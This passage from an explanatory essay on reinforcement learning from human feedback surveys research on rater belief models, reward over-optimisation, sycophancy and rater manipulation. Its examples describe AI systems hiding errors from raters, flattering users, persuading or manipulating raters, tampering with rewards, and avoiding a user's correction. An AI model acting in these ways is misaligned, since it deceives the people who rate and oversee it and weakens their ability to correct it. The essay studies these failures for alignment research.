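The last row adds 10 to one return and subtracts 10 from the other. This change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, so it is in ker B. The change is also in im Γ, because the two successes involve different states whose rewards can change independently. A learner that knows the rater's beliefs perfectly may still choose this return function and train the system to hide its errors.

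The NumPy example also has two trajectories that look the same, a quiet success and no attempt, yet the ambiguity is zero. The system can fail to install NumPy with or without installing Python first, and the log shows which failure occurred. Comparing the returns for these failures gives the value of installing Python, and from that we can work out the return for installing Python and then stopping. The average return for a silent log then gives the value of a quiet success. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a quiet success or no attempt, and values it at 2.5 more than stopping, then a quiet success must be worth 5 more than stopping.

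This calculation works only because returns are sums of state rewards. When observations aren't random and some trajectories look alike, B always loses information, and only this restriction on the returns can make up for the loss. If the rater cared about how events fit together in ways a sum over states couldn't represent, the ambiguity could reappear.

### Testing a belief-aware learner

Lang and colleagues used a simulated rater to compare ordinary and belief-aware learning in both examples. In the table, suspicion is again the rater's probability that a failure was hidden, and trust is the rater's probability that silence means NumPy was installed.

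| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware version | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Tries to install openly | Stops after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Installs with a verbose log | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

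Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings. The belief-aware version found it in three, although the rater was no better informed. In the second row, for example, the rater still undervalues stopping, but the learner's model of the rater accounts for this.

The theory explains both NumPy successes, because the ratings determine the return function there. It doesn't explain the successful CUDA run, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. In that setting, returns of −39 for an openly logged success and 61 for a success with errors hidden would also fit the ratings of a rater who thinks the two equally likely. A learner that inferred these returns would value hiding errors at 0.1 × 61 + 0.9 × (−5) = 1.6 and stopping at 1, so it would hide errors. Hiding errors is actually worth −3.4, less than the −2.5 that ordinary RLHF achieves. A belief-aware learner can therefore do more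 harm than one that ignores beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning algorithms that act cautiously when several return functions fit the ratings.

The tests also gave the learner the exact probability of every choice and the full matrix B, neither of which a developer would have. Writing out B for a real task is impossible, since a process with 20 steps and 10 possible states at each step has up to 10²⁰ trajectories. Raters also differ in their beliefs.

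### Small errors in the belief model

A developer will know B only approximately at best. Theorem 5.4 of Lang and colleagues shows that small errors are tolerable when the ambiguity is zero. If the developer's matrix differs from B by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The double bars denote the size of a vector. Q depends on B but not on ρ, so halving the error in the belief model halves the largest possible error in the inferred returns. Q is large when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between trajectories.

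Suppose a rater values outcome X at 10 and outcome Y at 0, and there are two possible observations. After one, the rater gives X a 60% chance, and after the other, a 40% chance. The rater therefore values the observations at 6 and 4, a gap only a fifth as large as the true gap between X and Y. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can multiply the gap of 2 by five to recover the true gap of 10. If the developer instead thinks the rater's probabilities are 65% and 35%, they infer a gap of 6.7, which is too small but still ranks X above Y.

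If the rater's probabilities are 51% and 49%, the apparent gap is only 0.2. A developer who thinks they are 49% and 51% will infer a gap of −10 and conclude that Y is better. The error in each probability is smaller than before, but it reverses the result because the rater's beliefs carry so little information. The theorem excludes this case by requiring ρ to be small enough.

Even where the theorem applies, the guarantee can be loose. Lang and colleagues give a simpler bound for square matrices like this one. In the 60% example, it allows an error of up to 50 in a policy's estimated return, while the actual error is at most 1.7. The theorem is a good reason to expect better belief models to produce better rewards, but a developer can't use it to determine when a model is good enough to use.

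### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as how accurate or readable a report is. Each trajectory has every feature to some degree, which they call its strength. The return is the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater values that feature:

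G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

Here ξ is a trajectory, ω is a feature, λ is the feature's true strength and R is its value. The rater evaluates the trajectory using the same values, but with the strengths they believe the features have. This covers raters who see everything and still can't judge it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

Suppose a rater values full accuracy at a and full readability at b. One report seems fully accurate and half as readable as it could be, and the feedback shows that the rater thinks it is worth 5, so a + 0.5b = 5. Another seems half accurate and fully readable, and the rater thinks it is worth 4, so 0.5a + b = 4. Solving the two equations gives a = 4 and b = 2. Now the system writes a fully readable report that seems fully accurate but is completely false. The rater thinks it is worth 6, but its actual accuracy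 is 0, so its return is only 2.

The learner gets this right only if it can detect that the report is false. Modelling the rater's beliefs lets it infer what the rater values, but it still needs an independent way to determine what happened.

A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds, for example, when the rater's beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Suppose instead that the rater judges accuracy entirely by readability, so every report seems as accurate as it is readable. The ratings then depend only on a + b, the sum of the values the rater places on accuracy and readability, and can't be used to find either value separately. The model is incomplete because real reports can be readable and false. This is a problem because raters who can't tell accurate reports from fluent ones are those whose ratings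 most need correcting.

Nobody has a list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model. A model covers the true belief model if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. If it is also complete, the learner can use it in place of the true model. A model covers the true one if the rater's features are weighted sums of the model's features and the same weights also fit the rater's beliefs about the observations. For example, a developer might model false claims and missing sources separately while the rater thinks only about reliability. The developer's model still covers the true one if the same weighted sum of the two features gives both the actual reliability and the reliability the rater perceives.

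Adding features makes it easier to cover the rater's concepts, but each one adds a value that the learner must infer. A very detailed model may therefore cover the true one without being complete. Known regularities can reduce the number of values to infer. For example, if a rater doesn't care whether a robot passes a table on the left or the right, the developer can require both routes to have the same return.

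Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, like those behind chatbots. They take the idea from sparse autoencoders, which linearly map a language model's internal activity to features people can interpret. If the internal features of a suitably adapted foundation model also map linearly to the rater's concepts, developers would not need to list those concepts.

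The proposal is preliminary and intended as a starting point for experiments. It places a heavy demand on the foundation model, which must represent both what happened and what the rater thinks happened. Finding interpretable features inside a model doesn't show that one translation works for both. If the model shared the rater's misconception, it would represent the two identically, and the method couldn't correct the rater's error.

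### Learning beliefs and values together

A developer who doesn't know the rater's beliefs can try to infer them from the same feedback as the values. Suppose a rater wants a robot to carry an umbrella when it fetches the shopping. Carrying it has a penalty of 1, and the rater's choices show that taking it still looks better to them by 1. The expected penalty from wet shopping must then be 2. The rater may think that rain has a 50% chance and wet shopping has a penalty of 4, or that rain has a 10% chance and wet shopping has a penalty of 20. Both fit the rater's choices, which depend only on the probability of rain multiplied by the penalty for wet shopping.

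If the true chance of rain is 10%, the robot's best choice depends on the loss from being caught in the rain without an umbrella. If that loss is 4, the expected loss is 0.4, and the robot should leave the umbrella at home. If it is 20, the expected loss is 2, and the robot should take the umbrella.

To remove the uncertainty about rain, the developer can ask the rater to compare two finished trips, one with wet shopping and the other with dry shopping and an umbrella, rather than asking more questions about umbrellas on similar days, which won't help. A rater with β = 1 picks the dry trip about 95% of the time if the penalty for wet shopping is 4, and almost always if it is 20. Once the developer knows the penalty, they can infer the rater's belief about rain from the original choices. This assumes that the rater has the same values in both questions and acts sensibly on their beliefs, which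 is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

Researchers have tried this kind of joint inference in limited settings. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Gong and Zhang's *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) presents a method for inferring a reward function and a person's beliefs about a robot from the same ratings. They tested it in simulation and on people misled by the robot's appearance, and reported that it recovered the true preferences. These results depend on the researchers choosing the right kind of bias to look for.

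A wrong assumption about the rater's beliefs can make things worse. Suppose the umbrella rater correctly puts the chance of rain at 10% and hates wet shopping, but the developer assumes that the rater overestimates rain. The learner then infers a penalty of 4 for wet shopping, and the robot leaves the umbrella at home, whereas a robot trained with ordinary RLHF would have taken it. Skalse and Abate's 2022 work, which Lang and colleagues cite, also concerns how a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong rewards.

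How accurate such a model has to be depends on where its errors are. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) constructs small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but the researchers designed these biases to do as much damage as possible. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. This is more encouraging than the Armstrong-Mindermann result and fits the robustness theorem for belief models, though both guarantees require conditions that developers would have to check for their own raters.

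Changing what some raters see could reduce the need for an accurate belief model. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views. In the CUDA example, a rater who saw the commands could compare a success with errors logged and a success with errors hidden, and would choose them equally often. This would show that the two are worth the same and rule out the return function in the last row of the earlier table.

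## Whether small rating errors stay small under optimisation

Even a good model of the rater's beliefs leaves some errors in the reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks even small errors could be fatal. He argues this in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. A developer might instead expect slightly wrong ratings to produce a slightly worse system, because most measuring instruments have small errors and are still useful.

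Yudkowsky claims that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so whatever best predicts the ratings must also predict the errors. A system that learns well from feedback will therefore learn that outcomes which fool people score highly, and if it also optimises well, it will find those outcomes. He concludes that a system able to "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators" would kill them.

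In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be so dangerous. Wentworth replies that it wouldn't be if the errors were slight everywhere, but he worries that ratings are roughly right in familiar cases and wildly wrong in others. In one of his examples, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of his memory of it. A park designed to maximise ratings given afterwards could therefore have a few superb rides and very long queues. With much stronger optimisation, a system rated on snapshots of the world might perfect whatever appears in them and neglect everything else.

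### Random errors and shared errors

Psychologists and AI researchers have found many systematic errors in people's judgements, so Yudkowsky's first premise is well supported. It is less clear whether a learner reproduces these errors. In Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist points out that neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. Biased ratings might then make a system only a little worse.

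In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, the best network still recognised 91% of new digits. An image with 101 labels at that level would have the right digit about 11 times and each wrong digit about 10 times, and with enough data a network can learn the right answer from that narrow lead. The networks performed about as well when some wrong digits were more common than others, until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

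Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a related result for errors that are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With K possible answers and unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy if the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 90% for recognising ten digits and 50% for a comparison, which has only two possible answers.

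Yudkowsky's argument is about cases beyond that limit, where most raters make the same mistake. The digit experiments give reason to expect that a network will learn such a mistake. If 70% of raters prefer a fake grasp to a clumsy real one, for example, a network that ignores the minority will learn to prefer the fake.

Less common mistakes can matter too. The digit tests counted only each network's top answer, but a reward model also learns how often raters choose each output. If raters pick a true answer over a false one 95% of the time, the true answer's score is 2.9 higher. At 70%, it is only 0.85 higher, so a false answer with a more pleasant tone can more easily outscore it.

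Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, require a truly robust training method to produce the same model even under severe label noise. A method could come closer to this by giving less weight to labels that conflict with the rest of the data. This weighting would not help with an error shared by most labels of a given kind, because the correct labels would then look like the outliers.

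In the comments on Davis's dialogue, readers argued about a 2023 OpenAI experiment in which a weak language model labelled training data for a stronger one. One commenter estimated that the weak model was right about 60% of the time on language tasks, and that the strong model agreed with about 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. On those estimates, the strong model would be wrong on 34% of questions, and would share the weak model's mistake on 28%. Another commenter objected that both models could fail on the same hard questions without one copying the other. Stronger models also shared fewer of the weak model's mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better learners reproduce more of their supervisors' errors.

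### Choosing the best of n

The effect of optimisation is easiest to see when a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating. Suppose each rating U is the sum of a true value V and an error X:

U = V + X

The true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of the values and have the same mean and standard deviation, but their distribution is either normal or heavy-tailed (a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled). The normal distribution is light-tailed, so extreme errors are very rare. An error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates with the normal distribution and about once in 600 with the heavy-tailed one.

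| Candidates (n) | Winner's average true value, light-tailed error | Winner's average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With light-tailed errors, a very high rating usually comes from a high value and a large error together, because two fairly unusual numbers are more likely than one extraordinary one. On average, half of the highest rating is true value. The highest-rated of a million candidates has an average rating of 6.9 and an average value of 3.4, so the rating overstates the value, but searching still helps.

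With heavy-tailed errors, a very high rating usually comes from one very large error. The highest-rated of a million candidates has an average rating of about 81, but its true value is hardly better than that of a candidate picked at random. A developer who tried only 10 or 100 candidates would see ratings and true values rise together, and would have no warning that searching further would lower the true value of the selected candidate.

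*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for a rule that accepts any candidate rated above a threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the threshold rises, the average value of the accepted candidates grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed enough. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, it falls back to the average for all candidates.

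Neither result is worse than choosing at random, because the errors are independent of the values. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same model, states that its assumptions rule out unlimited harm. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires errors that specifically favour harmful outcomes. Such errors can be tolerable under weak optimisation but become disastrous as optimisation strengthens. Suppose one candidate in a million is a trick with a rating of 100 and a true value of −1,000, and the other errors are light-tailed. A sample of 1,000 candidates contains a trick only 0.1% of the time, which lowers the winner's average value from 2.3 to about 1.3. A sample of a million contains one 63% of the time, and the average falls to about −630.

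Rating errors can also stop the true value from rising even when they don't favour harmful outcomes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a rater judges extreme outcomes perfectly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. A rating of 6 is much more likely to come from an ordinary outcome with a large error than from an outcome whose true value is 6. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of outcomes rated above a threshold tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because the best ordinary outcomes need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but the true value stops growing in either case.

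A reader of Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue rejects writing a rating as value plus error, because this suggests that every rating contains some true value. In unfamiliar situations, the rating and the true value might be unrelated. One of the researchers behind the theorems answers that the connection is not a coincidence, because training makes a reward model track features that matter to people. That is a good reason to expect some connection in new situations, though he agrees that independence is an extremely strong assumption.

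### Staying close to the base model

RLHF doesn't have to search every possible output. The optimist in Davis's dialogue argues that current systems get most of their abilities from imitating human text. RLHF then makes a fairly small adjustment, and the penalty for moving away from the base model keeps it small. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

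Q(x) is the base model's probability of giving output x, and P(x) is the trained system's. The divergence is large when the trained system often gives outputs that the base model almost never would. Taking the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of about 5.9.

The penalty for diverging from the base model does little to prevent behaviour the base model already shows occasionally. If one in 1,000 of the base model's answers is flattering, a system can flatter every time at a divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. Internet text also contains plenty of threats, bribes and lies, so staying close to a model of it doesn't rule them out.

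Kwa and colleagues also found that when ratings are heavy-tailed, a system can get a very high average rating while hardly moving from the base model. In the best-of-n example, about one candidate in 5 billion has a rating above 1,000. A system that produces such candidates 1% of the time and otherwise acts like the base model raises its average rating by at least 10, with a divergence from the base model of about 0.17. If it produces candidates rated above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The average true value barely changes in either case. The theorem shows only that such systems exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different kind.

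They also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings, and one of the two to score 16,000 chatbot outputs. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. This suggests that the extreme loophole was not available in these models. However, the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, and no search could cover all possible strings.

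### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 what happens as optimisation gets stronger. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised outputs against the smaller models and checked them with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n selection, they found that the large model's score followed

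score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly errors erode it. The peak is at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the score is back where it started, and beyond that the system is worse than if it had never been optimised. Larger reward models held up better.

Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause this decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in Gao's reward models depended on the true value, so that outputs with high errors also had features that the large model scored low. They can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in those models.

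Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with human raters in 2020, when they trained a model to summarise text. At first, optimising against the reward model produced summaries that people preferred. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising but the summaries got worse, and some contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

These experiments are strong evidence that optimisation finds errors in a learned reward model. But they treat the final judge, whether a large model or a person, as correct, so they couldn't detect an output that fooled both the reward model and the judge. The researchers knew that something had gone wrong because the summaries looked bad to people. Testing Yudkowsky's argument about raters requires a standard more accurate than the ratings. Wen and colleagues had one in their study of misleading answers and programs, and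 they found signs of deceptive inflation, though their setup made such inflation unusually likely.

### Sycophancy, a known rater bias

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants and traced it partly to human preferences. In the comparisons they analysed, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Optimising against the reward models made some kinds of sycophancy worse, but sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so rater bias was not the only cause.

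A mild bias of this kind does the most harm where the truth is hard to check. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, which adds 0.41 to its score. If they choose the correct one of two equally agreeable answers 80% of the time, correctness adds 1.39, and a correct answer still beats a more agreeable false one 73% of the time. But if they choose the correct one only 55% of the time, correctness adds 0.20, and the more agreeable false answer scores higher.

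In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new model had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

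This episode is good evidence for part of Yudkowsky's argument. The raters had a predictable bias, training amplified it, and the usual measurements improved as the model got worse. But the damage was limited, and OpenAI could reverse it because users noticed. OpenAI also mixed several rewards and changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from user ratings.

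Developers can reduce a bias once they know about it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 with a score that penalised sycophancy. In an early measurement, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. But users' preference for such answers remains. In a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality. A developer who relies on users' ratings alone would therefore still reward flattery.

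### From a worse product to a catastrophe

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on what a system learns to pursue. A system trained on ratings might learn to aim for high ratings, or for something closer to what the raters had in mind. Christiano described a similar choice in 2015 for a system that labels videos. It could learn to recognise apples, or to predict when a person would write "apple". Only the second rule could lead the system to label a video "apple" because the video offers viewers $100 to do so.

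Wentworth expects training to favour pursuing ratings, because this earns more reward whenever ratings and human welfare differ. Tyre doubts that this would erase everything else a system learns, since it may pick up simple rules, such as not harming people, before it can model the rating process in any detail. Wentworth answers that a more general intelligence will probably rely less on such rules and more on planning. Tyre considers this a reasonable guess but still has doubts, partly because GPT-4 seemed quite general without obviously working that way.

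Commenters on Davis's dialogue also disagree about how many errors people could survive. One points out that 90% accuracy would be far too low for a powerful system that people use a vast number of times. Even if each decision had a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through 10,000 independent decisions without one would be 37%. Another replies that the errors might not be independent, since a system that reflects on its goals could notice that a decision to harm people was unlike its other decisions. This would help only if its goals were sound to begin with.

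The evidence supports the claims that raters make systematic errors, that learners can reproduce the errors most raters share, and that optimisation can amplify them. It doesn't establish that current training produces systems that pursue ratings at any cost, or that such systems would find a lethal way to do so. The optimist in Davis's dialogue is reassured that researchers can study today's failures and correct them before systems become more powerful. Wentworth, replying as the pessimist, argues that this works worst for errors that raters don't notice. When a chatbot invents a citation that nobody checks, or repeats a falsehood that its raters believe, raters score the answer highly and nobody knows it needs fixing.

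## The incentive to manipulate raters

The raters described so far made mistakes that the system had not caused, and the system learned to exploit those mistakes during training. A system that talks to its raters, or works for them over months, can also raise its ratings by changing the raters themselves.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation means changing a rater's beliefs, preferences or feelings to obtain a higher rating. Casper and colleagues' formula for feedback, y = f(H, x, ε), helps to distinguish it from exploiting a rater's error. The robot that faked a grasp produced an output x that the rater H misread, and a clearer view fixed the problem. Manipulation instead changes H. Suppose a household robot persuades its owner, over several weeks, that broken plates don't matter much. The owner now approves of kitchens they would once have rated lower, and a better camera won't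 help. The distinction isn't sharp, because a lie relies on the rater's existing trust and also gives them a new false belief.

A system can tamper with the recorded reward without influencing the rater, by changing the number after the rater has given it or changing the program that calculates it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets players run any code by making particular moves. A capable system could use such a bug to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues also count improper influence on feedback as tampering, but the two problems need different protection. Secure storage protects the recorded number, but it can't correct a rating that a manipulated rater gave sincerely.

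Honest persuasion is harder to separate from manipulation, since it also changes beliefs and can raise the rating. If the robot explains that a dark patch on the counter is a burn that cleaning can't remove, the owner learns something true and relevant. A useful test is whether the system would also have mentioned a fact that lowered its rating. A system that reports only its successes fails this test, even if everything it reports is true.

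*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four features of manipulation: an incentive to influence people, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is an unreliable sign because some manipulation works even when the victim sees what is happening. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip. Intent is also hard to apply to AI systems, because training can strengthen a behaviour that raises ratings without the system planning anything. The resulting ratings are just as misleading, so "in order to" in the definition also covers such behaviour.

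### Improving the outcome or persuading the rater

Suppose a system can take one of two actions. Improving the outcome has a true value of 1 and gets a rating of 1. Persuading the rater that a bad outcome is excellent has a true value of −1 and gets a rating of 3. A system that maximises ratings will choose persuasion, which raises the rating by 2 and lowers the true value by 2. Comparisons also favour persuasion, since a Boltzmann-rational rater with β = 1 has an 88% chance of preferring the bad outcome.

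The incentive depends on how persuasive the system is. Suppose persuasion works with probability p, and the rater gives the bad outcome −1 when it fails. The expected rating for trying is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is greater than 1 only if p is above 50%. A system that persuades people 40% of the time does better by improving the outcome, but persuasion becomes the better strategy if its success rate rises to 60%. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes the general point that systems with little influence over people will probably have little incentive to change them. The good behaviour of an unpersuasive system is therefore weak evidence about how a more persuasive one would behave under the same training.

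### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each relevant quantity, such as an action, the state of the world or the system's objective, and an arrow wherever one quantity can directly affect another. To check for an incentive to influence the rater's beliefs, we look for a path of arrows that starts at one of the system's actions, passes through those beliefs and ends at the objective. A system that maximises future ratings has two paths to its objective:

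action → state of the world → rating → objective

action → rater's beliefs → rating → objective

Developers want the system to earn its ratings through the state of the world, but the path through the rater's beliefs is open too.

An incentive requires such a path, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The system must also be able to cause the change, and the change must increase its reward. In the two-action example, the path through the rater's beliefs exists at any value of p, but manipulation increases the reward only when p is above 50%.

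Paths that return to the system's own actions are less worrying. Suppose the rater's beliefs affect the objective only through the rater's answers, which the system uses to choose its next action. According to Everitt and colleagues, the system's only reason to influence those beliefs is then to make them more informative. For example, it might show the rater two ways of stacking plates before asking which is better.

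Removing the arrow from actions to beliefs would also remove the incentive, but a rater has to learn what the system did to rate it. Researchers have therefore tried to break the path later, between the rater's beliefs and the objective.

### Scoring outcomes by the rater's present evaluation

One design scores predicted outcomes by the rater's evaluation as it is now. Dewey discussed this idea in 2011, and Everitt and colleagues trace it back to Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let θₜ stand for the rater's way of evaluating things at time t. At time k, the two designs maximise different totals:

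Future ratings: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)

Present evaluation: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

A system that maximises future ratings can gain by changing the rater's θₜ. Under the present-evaluation design, changing the rater later doesn't affect the scores, because θₖ is already fixed. If the present rater would give the bad outcome −1 after learning what really happened, persuading the later rater to approve of it still scores −1, so the system improves the outcome instead.

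The evaluation has to reflect the raters' judgment before the system has persuaded them. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is fixed while the system trains on it, and the system can't go back and change the raters. But those raters read each output before judging it, and if some outputs persuaded them, the reward model has learned to give persuasive outputs high scores. The evaluation also has to be based on a true description of the outcome. Everitt and colleagues treat misleading information about the state of the world as a separate problem that needs its own solution.

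Another problem arises when the rater wants to correct the evaluation. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the robot visits, and the robot can also change the reward settings itself. A robot that maximises future reward changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both. A present-evaluation robot judges its future actions by its current reward function. If it anticipates the correction, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because the correction would make its later actions worse by that measure. If it could talk, it would have a reason to persuade the user that the reward function was correct.

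Everitt and colleagues propose having the robot plan as if it will always keep its present evaluation. It then has no reason to avoid or prevent the correction, and in their example it eventually collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to prepare for corrections or protect a good evaluation from accidents. For example, it might spend an hour moving rocks into the goal area and another hour moving them out again after a correction.

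The present evaluation must also score the state of the world rather than the rater's later approval. If an owner's present standard is "I want to be happy with the kitchen tonight", the robot has a reason to influence how the owner feels tonight.

A fixed evaluation still contains errors, such as those caused by the belief that rinsing sterilises a baby's bottle. The system has no incentive to strengthen this belief or to correct it.

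### Learning that the system cannot steer

A system that keeps learning what the rater wants could correct some of these errors, but it might also steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Success as a banker earns a reward of 10 and success as a doctor earns 1, because banking is easier to achieve.

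Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so carried a penalty of 1 whichever career followed, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. The child accepts a loss that would be bad for a future banker or doctor, just to get the easier goal.

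Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the system's actions can't change the expected result of the learning. Such a process can still give the system an incentive to manipulate it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system will play White or Black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will be rewarded for losing. Whether or not it does this, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded if White wins, so the process is unriggable. But the system will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

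The stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the system learns only about facts its actions can't change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them reveals the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. Suppose a system is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. It then has a reason to do the writing itself. That reason disappears if the system is instead told to pursue the goal the person would have written if it had never been switched on, because anything the system writes in the envelope reveals nothing about what that goal would have been.

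The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid where a robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and gave the banker and doctor goals equal weight if it asked neither. The counterfactual learner pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whose answer the researchers defined as correct.

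| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner's reward by its own reckoning | Ordinary learner's true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner never asks, because asking would commit it to a goal worth 1 point, while not asking lets it collect the money and count half of the 10 points, or 5. A system that learns from raters could likewise avoid a question because the answer it predicts would make its task harder.

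The counterfactual learner's success depends on the default the researchers chose. If the mother is mistaken, the learner acts on her mistake. Developers also have to define what counts as asking a parent, and the system has to predict what a rater it never influenced would say. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers must get much of it right in advance. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual system may ignore a real correction if the rater would not have made it in the imagined case. Such a system may also have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it uses unpleasant means, such as interrogating the rater.

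### When preferences themselves change

These designs try to prevent the system from influencing the rater. But people's preferences change, and people sometimes want help changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore models a person as having a different reward function for each state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind.

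In one of their examples, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to the first one, so it scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

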